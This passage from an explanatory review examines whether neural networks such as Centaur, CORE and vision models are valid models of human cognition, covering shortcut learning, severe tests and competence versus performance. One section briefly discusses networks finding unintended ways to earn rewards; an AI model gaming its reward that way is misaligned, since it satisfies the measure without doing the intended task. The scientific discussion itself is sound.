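Live Science asked Centaur's creators about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no response when it published its article. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, told Live Science that the results "shift the burden of proof" but don't refute the broader programme. Ding said the work was not meant to deny Centaur's value.

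### Taking the transcript apart

In August 2026, Oh and Gobet tested this criticism on many more experiments. They fine-tuned 14 smaller language models on Psych-101 and used eight of them, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, to find out which parts of a transcript matter. They altered the transcripts of 32 experiments and could compare the results with random guessing for 27 of them.

The most informative change put placeholders, such as "a shape" or "some points", in place of what people saw and won. The text kept its layout and the past choices, so networks that needed only these should still have done well.

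The score is the share of the network's advantage over guessing that remains:

R = (ln k − altered loss) / (ln k − original loss)

where k is the number of possible responses. With two options, a network whose loss rises from 0.44 to 0.49 keeps (0.69 − 0.49) / (0.69 − 0.44), or 80 percent of its advantage.

| What the networks could read | Average R |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
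| Placeholders instead of content, minimal instructions | −0.12 |
| Past choices and minimal instructions only | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions did little harm, as Liu and Ding had found. Removing what people saw and won accounted for about three quarters of the total loss and left the networks worse than guessing. Oh and Gobet argue that this is hard to reconcile with pure shortcut learning. Predictions from past choices held up in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average across the 27 experiments.

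A negative score means that a network did worse than guessing, which happens when it confidently predicts the wrong answers. These networks had never trained on transcripts full of placeholders, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar text. To find out how much past choices alone can predict, researchers would have to train a new network only on those choices. None of the four conditions removed the past choices while keeping the task, so they also can't show how much the networks relied on those choices when the whole transcript was available.

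Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In the odd-one-out task with three objects, each trial is independent of the others, and shuffling hardly changed the networks' predictions. In a task where people chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, each offer depended on the previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. A good predictor should behave this way, although the test covered only two experiments.

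#### Small networks, familiar experiments

Centaur's size mattered little for familiar experiments. With enough added weights, a model of 0.6 billion weights predicted new participants about as well as Centaur. The eight networks scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on experiments from Psych-101. On 18 experiments outside the collection, they scored between 0.79 and 1.03, and the larger networks generally did better.

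Fine-tuning was also less reliable on the new experiments. All 14 fine-tuned models had beaten the best model without fine-tuning on the familiar experiments, but only three beat its score of 0.87 on the new ones. Oh and Gobet therefore recommend such networks for estimating the noise ceiling, but only for the kinds of experiment the networks were trained on.

### People do repeat themselves

Using past choices to predict the next one can be valid because people form habits. Many hand-built models of learning include a tendency to repeat a choice whether or not it was rewarded. If a person in a slot-machine task sticks with option B out of habit, a network that predicts B on the basis of their past choices has captured a real pattern in their behavior.

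Past choices also show how a person tends to choose. Someone who has turned down ten risky lotteries will probably turn down the next. Hand-built models usually capture such differences through settings fitted to each participant. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that the method used to test Centaur puts these models at a disadvantage, because they must predict the choices of people they were not fitted to. Centaur can adjust to a new person by reading their earlier choices, so some of its lead may come from learning about the individual.

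Past choices contain indirect information about the task. A person who keeps pressing B has often been winning with B, so repetition helps predict the next choice until the winning machine changes. A network that relies on repetition will then miss the person's switch. Repetition is a shortcut feature in that situation, because the rest of the transcript shows that B has stopped winning.

#### When the winning machine changes

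Suppose a person chooses one machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then chooses the other machine 45 times. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule plays the game itself, it never switches, because it hasn't learned when to switch, which is what the experiment was designed to study.

Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a choice between two machines, one that paid out 80 percent of the time and one that paid out 20 percent. They reversed the odds after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the choices of a simple simulated learner better than Llama did. But when it had to continue from its own choices, it adapted only weakly to the reversal. In some runs it kept choosing the first machine, and in others it seemed to switch at random. Llama, which had no training on human choices, behaved more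 like the simulated learner.

They found a similar gap in the slot-machine task that Binz and colleagues had used in their own simulations. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, and make better choices as the game goes on. Centaur's simulated choices did not show this pattern, even though the task was in its training data. Both results can be right, because Binz and colleagues compared total rewards and overall exploration, and a player can earn about as much as people do without changing strategy the way they do.

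In a card-sorting task that Centaur had not trained on, the rule changed without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking with an old rule and by losing track of the right one.

### A much smaller model

In October 2026, two of Centaur's creators proposed a very different model, CORE, in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026). They built it from a few established ideas about memory and learning. CORE has 452,608 weights, less than a hundred-thousandth as many as Centaur. It reads transcripts as a series of speech sounds and has never trained on any other text.

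CORE has six layers of memory. At each step, a layer lets old memories fade, compares the new input with what it expected, and stores part of the difference. For a single number, the rule is

new memory = α × old memory + β × (input − α × old memory)

where α sets how much of the old memory survives and β how much of the surprise is stored. Suppose that the memory for a machine is 10 points, α is 0.9 and β is 0.5. The faded memory is 9. If the machine now pays 15, the surprise is 6, and the new memory is 9 + 3 = 12. In CORE the memories are tables of numbers, and both α and β depend on the context.

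Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to about seven million choices from 137 experiments in Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101. On new sessions from the same studies, its average loss per choice was about 0.44, compared with 0.65 for Centaur. It beat Centaur in 47 of 62 studies.

That comparison favours CORE, which had trained on other sessions from all of these studies. Centaur had trained on the earlier collection, and Binz and Schulz had also rewritten the transcripts. For a better comparison, they trained a transformer of similar design on the same data. Its loss was about 0.55, and CORE beat it in every study. The transformer read pieces of words instead of speech sounds, but this explains little of the gap, because switching CORE to pieces of words raised its loss by only about a tenth of that gap.

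CORE was trained only on these transcripts, so it can't understand language the way a person does, yet it predicts button presses well. A good score is therefore poor evidence that Centaur understands its instructions, although it may understand them.

#### Effects found and missed

Binz and Schulz also ran CORE by itself in simulated experiments, the kind of test Centaur had done poorly on. CORE reproduced 50 (75 percent) of the 67 effects that the original studies had reported and that reanalysis of the human data confirmed. It reproduced all 11 effects on exploration and 10 of 11 on learning from reward, but only 7 of the 12 effects on language and social judgment, many of which depend on knowledge from outside the laboratory.

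CORE failed to match students in the version of the alien athletes experiment with four cues and no hints. Students did not get better with practice, but CORE did. Students may have been unable to keep track of so many cues, and CORE seems not to have learned this limit from their choices.

CORE was trained on data from the experiments it simulated, so these results don't show that it can predict how people will behave in a new experiment. Binz and Schulz also acknowledge that CORE's computations are not interpretable, although the principles behind it are.

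### Telling a habit from an artifact

Liu and Ding give an example of a cue that is a feature of a dataset rather than of human behavior. In multiple-choice reading tests, "All above choices are correct" is often the right answer, and language models trained on such tests learn to pick it even when it is wrong. A network trained on human choices could learn a similar cue. If every participant sees the same lotteries in the same order, and most press N on the twelfth trial, the network might learn to predict N there without using the description of the lottery.

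Researchers can test for this by repeating the experiment with new people, a new order and different keys. If people still prefer the same lottery, their preference doesn't depend on the order or the keys. A network that still predicts N on the twelfth trial has learned the position. Shuffling transcripts of independent trials is an easier version of this test, but it can't replace new human data.

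A habit of repeating choices needs a different test, because even a real habit can hide what else the network has failed to learn. The most useful trials are those where habit and the task favor different choices, such as the first few after a machine stops paying. Researchers can score these trials separately, so that hundreds of easy repetitions don't dominate the result. They can then let the network make its own choices and see whether it switches about as quickly as people do.

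Researchers can also compare a network trained only on people's past choices with one trained on the full transcript. The first network's score shows how predictable people are from their own history, and any improvement in the second must come from information about the task. If that improvement disappears in experiments that neither network has trained on, the second network may have learned details specific to the experiments it trained on.

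Centaur's simulations can be useful where past choices matter less. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), researchers used them to look for theories of how people choose between options with several features. The trials were independent and gave no feedback on whether a choice was correct, so Centaur had little sequential information to use. The task was also similar to one in Centaur's training data, and the researchers recommend using human participants for tasks that are less similar.

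## What a match or a mismatch proves

Centaur can predict someone's next choice without choosing for the same reasons. Similar doubts apply to the other experiments, whether or not the network matched people. Researchers have used such results to argue that people have a habit because of the conditions they live in, that a network works the way people do, or that a network is not a model of people.

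Much of the debate concerns vision. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argued that networks account for almost none of the results of psychological research. They replied to other researchers' commentaries with *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*.

### From training conditions to a reason

In 2023, Nancy Kanwisher, Meenakshi Khosla and Katharina Dobs defended the use of networks to ask why people perceive and think as they do. The argument has three premises:

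1. A network that learns a task under human conditions comes to behave like people.
2. Networks that learn the task under other conditions do not.
3. People also became good at the task under human conditions, through evolution or learning.

If all three are true, the human behaviour is probably an adaptation to those conditions. The hearing experiments fit this pattern, since networks trained without echoes did not show the precedence effect.

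#### Is the behaviour really the same?

A network may resemble people less than it first seems to. Turning a picture upside down impairs people's recognition of faces more than their recognition of other objects. The commentators Yovel and Abudarham wrote that networks show the same pattern. Bowers and colleagues replied that networks trained on equal numbers of pictures per category had as much trouble with upside-down birds as with upside-down faces. Most studies of people find a larger effect for faces, even among experts on another category.

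Yovel and her colleagues had suggested that birdwatchers still have more expertise with faces than with birds. Bowers and colleagues accept that future work may support this explanation. Whether the networks match people depends on whether that explanation is correct, which is still unsettled.

#### Are the other conditions the right ones?

What a match proves also depends on which other networks were tested. People tend to see colours in categories, so two shades look more different if one counts as green and the other as blue. De Vries and colleagues found a similar effect in a network trained to name objects, but not in one trained to classify scenes. They concluded that colour categories emerge from learning to recognize objects. Bowers and colleagues point out that, in the study's appendix, an untrained network also showed the effect to some degree. Part of the effect may therefore come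 from the network's structure or from the pictures.

The remedy is to compare more networks, including untrained ones. Bowers and colleagues praise a 2021 study of gloss for identifying the conditions under which networks do and do not share people's illusions. Networks that learned from pictures without labels made the same mistakes as people about how glossy a surface was, but networks trained with labels did not.

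#### Did people get there the same way?

Even when a network behaves as people do, people may have come to that behaviour through a different history. Suppose a computer program designs steep roofs for a snowy town, and flat ones when told that it never snows there. If the town's real roofs are steep, snow is a likely reason. But the first builders may have come from a rainy country and copied the roofs they knew.

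Language models learn to write grammatical sentences by predicting the next word. Houghton and colleagues note that a child learning to speak is probably trying to communicate thoughts and wishes instead. If so, the model and the child learn to produce grammatical sentences through different tasks, and the model's success is little evidence of how the child learns.

Defenders of the argument can reply that it doesn't require people and networks to learn in the same way. Evolution and gradient descent are very different processes, but both could favour ignoring echoes if echoes are misleading. Researchers could also test this explanation by comparing the precedence effect in people who grew up with many echoes and people who grew up with few. A difference would support the explanation, but finding none would not refute it, because evolution might have fixed the effect long ago.

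A more modest conclusion is also possible without any assumption about human history. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, describe networks as useful for proofs of principle. The gloss study, for example, showed that a learner can pick up a dimension like gloss from pictures alone, without built-in knowledge of how light and surfaces work. This undermines any theory that requires people to have such knowledge, whether or not they learn about gloss as the network did.

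### From prediction to mechanism

Networks can predict people's answers and brain activity, sometimes very well. Some researchers conclude from this that networks and people work alike. Their argument has two premises:

1. The network predicts people's behaviour or brain activity.
2. A network that predicts these works the way people do.

Language models' predictions of brain activity may be less impressive than they sound. Bowers and colleagues discuss a 2021 study in which language models predicted nearly 100 percent of the explainable variation in brain responses to written sentences. In three of the four datasets, only 4 to 10 percent of the total variation was explainable. Excluding the rest as noise is standard practice. More worryingly, the models also predicted activity outside the brain's language areas, in some analyses better than activity inside them.

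#### The wet street and the two clocks

The step from prediction to mechanism is more controversial. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, analyse it with formal logic. Let P mean "the network predicts people" and Q mean "the network works as people do". The argument then has the form

if P, then Q; P; therefore Q

This form is valid, but Guest and Martin see no reason to believe "if P, then Q". It is more plausible that if a network works as people do, it will predict them, which is "if Q, then P". Inferring Q from P and "if Q, then P" is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Rain at night leaves the street wet in the morning, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because a cleaning truck may have come by.

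Guest and Martin illustrate the problem with two clocks that look the same from outside, one run by clockwork and the other by a microchip. You can tell the time from either, but you can't learn how the clockwork one works by opening the one with the microchip.

They also think researchers apply the rule selectively. Anyone who accepts "if P, then Q" must also accept "if not Q, then not P". But when a network labels a slightly altered image of a panda "gibbon", researchers usually say that the network needs different training. They rarely conclude that its earlier agreement with people was an illusion.

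#### Choosing the best explanation

Scientists can reply that they are comparing rival explanations and inferring the one that best fits the evidence, not trying to prove anything by deduction. If the roofs and gardens are wet as well as the street, rain is a better explanation than a cleaning truck. Guest and Martin acknowledge that this kind of inference has the same logical form as affirming the consequent, so the form alone doesn't make it bad science. They worry that it requires a selection of good explanations, which they suspect the field doesn't have yet.

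The dispute then depends on whether researchers have tested the rival explanations. Bayes' rule shows why the choice of test matters. Suppose a network that relies on shape has a 95 percent chance of matching people on ordinary photographs, and one that relies on texture has a 90 percent chance. A match multiplies the odds that a network relies on shape rather than texture by 95/90, or about 1.06, which barely changes them. If the chances are 90 and 5 percent on pictures where shape and texture conflict, a match multiplies the odds by 18.

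Many comparisons resemble the test with ordinary photographs. In the model recovery experiments, even millions of choices were often not enough to identify which network had produced them.

Two of the commentators, Love and Mok, cite a study that went beyond prediction. Researchers mathematically converted people's brain responses to pictures and used them to replace the activity in one layer of a network shown the same pictures. The network still recognized objects more often than chance, which the researchers took as evidence that its representations resembled the brain's. But its accuracy fell from about 80 percent to below 10 percent in one experiment, and from about 58 percent to below 2 percent in another. Bowers and colleagues add that the conversion might have turned the brain's information about shape into something a texture-based network could use.

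#### Severe tests

Bowers and colleagues want researchers to give networks severe tests, an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if it would very probably show a claim to be false when the claim is false. Mayo discusses their work in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, a 2026 post on the blog Error Statistics. She explains that data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had little chance of revealing the claim's flaws.

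In one of her examples, researchers trained people and networks to sort objects whose category depended on how their parts were arranged. Both seemed to learn the task. The researchers then rearranged the same parts, so that a part once above another was now below it. People typically changed their answers but the networks did not, so the networks had apparently learned which parts belonged to each category and ignored their arrangement.

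Bowers describes a similar test of Centaur in a comment on the post. People can usually repeat a list of about seven digits, but Centaur could often recall 256 correctly. It could also answer accurately in a reaction-time task with a response time of one millisecond. According to Bowers, an editor at *Nature* declined to publish these results, partly because Centaur's creators had acknowledged that it was not a theory and partly because nobody should expect it to match people in extreme situations.

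People ordinarily forget long lists of digits, so the result is strong evidence against Centaur as an explanation of how people remember. It is much weaker evidence against using Centaur to predict choices in familiar kinds of experiment.

Some commentators doubt that severe tests should come first. Love and Mok see little point in falsifying models that everyone knows to be wrong and incomplete, and would rather ask which model is most probable given the data. Bowers and colleagues reply that the answer depends on which data researchers include. They expect older models would often be the most probable if the data included more findings from psychology.

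In another commentary, Golan and colleagues warn that controlled experiments reflect their designers' assumptions and may miss what makes real scenes hard to recognize. Tests with many natural pictures avoid that problem, but Golan and colleagues admit that the results may be inconclusive. They want models that succeed at both kinds of test. The hearing experiments combined natural sounds with controlled changes.

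Bowers also blames journals and conferences, which he says prefer papers that report similarities. His evidence comes partly from rejections of his own group's work, so it doesn't show how common the preference is. But he sees some progress, such as a recent Brain-Score competition to build tests that make networks fail.

### What should a model do?

Researchers disagree partly about what a model is for. Connectionism is the view that intelligence emerges from large numbers of simple connected units, and Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, distinguish two tendencies within it. Before about 2010, connectionists mostly used networks to explore what a theory implies, and a leading member of the field warned that a good fit never shows that a model is the true explanation. Since then, some researchers have made prediction the main goal. Guest and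 Martin cite, among other examples, Josh McDermott's 2021 remark that the goal of the science is to predict what systems will do. But McDermott also led much of the research on hearing, in which his group retrained networks to find out why they matched people.

Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish between tools and models. A tool, such as a standard statistical test, helps scientists do their work but isn't what they want to understand. A model is a concrete version of a theory. They also distinguish statistical models from mechanistic ones. A statistical model could use past boiling times to predict how long a kettle will take to boil. A mechanistic model would calculate the time from the amount of water and the power of the heating element, so it would also explain why a half-full kettle boils sooner.

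Wichmann and Geirhos concluded in 2023 that networks were excellent tools but at best statistical models of vision, because nobody could explain the networks' decisions well enough. They called networks promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognize objects at a glance. They also allowed that vision may be too complicated for any simple model to predict well, in which case a good mechanistic model might be nearly as hard to understand as a network.

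On this view, a network that predicts accurately is a good statistical model, but the claim that it works the way people do needs further evidence. The argument from training conditions is less affected, because researchers can retrain a network to find out which conditions produce a behaviour even if they don't understand what any of its units do.

### From failure to disqualification

Failures can also lead researchers to conclusions that are too strong. The argument against a network has three premises:

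1. The network fails a test that people pass.
2. The failure shows that it lacks an ability people have.
3. A network without that ability is no model of people.

Bowers and colleagues supply much of the evidence for the first premise, including networks' trouble with the arrangement of parts. Several commentators thought the paper was recommending that psychologists abandon networks altogether, but Bowers and colleagues deny this. The first of the four approaches they recommend is to keep working with networks that recognize photographs while changing the networks' structure, training pictures and goals.

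They object to requiring that models of vision be able to process photographs. JIM, a model published in 1992, recognizes only simple line drawings but reproduces people's sensitivity to how parts fit together. One commentator, Spratling, thinks models that can't scale up to real images aren't worth evaluating. JIM fails that test, but the networks fail to reproduce people's sensitivity to part arrangement, so disqualifying models for a single failure would rule out both.

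#### Knowing and showing

A learner may have an ability and still fail to show it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does). Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists put on a puppet show for them, they stared longer at an object that floated without support than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know that objects fall, and may drop things because they can't control their hands well.

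Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer:

- *Give the network human limits.* Some alterations to adversarial images are so small that an ordinary screen cannot display them. People's failure to respond to these alterations is no evidence about how the mind processes pictures.
- *Give people the network's limits.* Many networks can't answer "none of these", so Zhou and Firestone made people choose from a fixed list of labels too.
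- *Fit the task to each.* People recognize an object from a small piece of a photograph until the piece gets slightly too small, and then their accuracy collapses. Networks' accuracy had seemed to decline gradually, but researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people. With pieces chosen to suit networks, their accuracy also collapsed.

Some failures remain after such precautions. In a 2018 study that Firestone discusses, nine convolutional networks learned to judge whether two simple shapes were touching, but did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one same-different problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. Poor eyesight, a strange list of labels or pictures chosen to suit people could not explain this gap. The finding applies only to those designs. Bowers and colleagues later reported that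 networks could succeed when the test pictures were similar to the training pictures.

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) apply the distinction to language models. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of blaming a failure on a missing ability when something else caused it. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When another researcher gave models a few worked examples, the models did as well as people or better.

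A model may also have too little computation for the task. Millière and Rathkopf tested a model that can take extra internal steps before answering. They gave it a sentence about someone who wanted to put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because the (blank) were too big. With few steps the model preferred "jars", but with more it preferred "glow sticks", the correct answer.

Researchers could explain away any failure this way. Millière and Rathkopf think studying a model's internal workings can help. If researchers can isolate a part of the network that solves the problem correctly, and show that another part interferes with it, they have evidence of a hidden ability. Without such evidence, or success on a fairer test, the failure should count against the network.

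#### A standard that people don't meet

The comparison can also be unfair because researchers overestimate people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation". *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) discusses four common complaints about networks: they need too much data, adversarial images fool them, nobody can interpret them, and they find unintended ways to earn rewards.

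People also take unintended shortcuts to rewards. In the video game *Fallout 4*, players found that they could gain experience points by building and dismantling statues of a baseball player, and some did so for 12 hours straight. We would say that the game's designers had rewarded the wrong thing, not that the players had failed to understand the game. So when a network takes such a shortcut, that is no evidence that it learns differently from people.

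People are also hard to interpret, even for themselves. In experiments on choice blindness, people choose one of several options, and the experimenter secretly gives them another. Most people then readily explain why they chose the option they were given, often without noticing the switch.

Buckner's reply to the complaint about data is less convincing. People need about 10 to 12 images per second to see continuous motion, so an infant who plays with a toy for ten minutes might get 6,000 to 7,200 views of it. Buckner also counts memories replayed during sleep and daydreaming, and arrives at tens of thousands of examples where common sense would count one. But successive views of a toy are nearly identical, and networks also go through the same pictures many times. The Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while its human opponent, Lee Sedol, cannot have played more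 than 50,000 in his life. Replay would have to turn each of his games into 2,000 to close that gap.

Answering the four complaints only removes some poor reasons for thinking that networks are unlike people, and Buckner doesn't claim that it proves the two are alike.

#### Capable or humanlike?

A network can have an ability without being a good model of how people use it. Millière and Rathkopf criticize "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a system that solves a problem differently from people has no real competence. For example, a language model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if people use another method.

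But cognitive scientists who want to explain how people add need a model that adds the way people do. A network that uses another method may be just as competent and still be the wrong explanation. Mechanistic chauvinism is a mistake about what the network can do, so avoiding it doesn't settle whether the network is a cognitive model.

The distinction between performance and competence is similarly limited. Firestone treats constraints on memory and attention as obstacles that can hide a system's knowledge. That makes sense for a linguist studying grammar, but someone who studies heuristics may want to explain those constraints and their effects. A network that can store 256 digits doesn't have the memory constraint that could hide its competence, so it can't explain why people take shortcuts when they run out of memory.

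#### Repairing a failure

A failure may rule out one network as a model of human cognition without ruling out networks in general. Training on repainted photographs gave a network a preference for shape, so its design had not made its original preference for texture permanent. But removing a failure doesn't always make a network more humanlike. In the experiments on feature blindness, a network with the same preference for shape relied on another cue when that cue worked better, while people mostly kept relying on shape.

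Love and Mok answer Bowers and colleagues with another repair, which uses a small network to detect shortcut features. If the small network can classify a picture, the picture may contain an easy cue, so a larger network gives that picture less weight in training. Bowers and colleagues object that this fails when most pictures contain the cue, as in an experiment where a single pixel revealed the answer in 80 to 100 percent of them. A large network could also find complicated cues that a small one would miss and people would ignore.

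They also point out that people often rely on simple cues, so a model of people should learn to use the same ones and ignore the others. A network trained not to rely on any simple cue might ignore the single pixel, but it could also lose some heuristics it shares with people.
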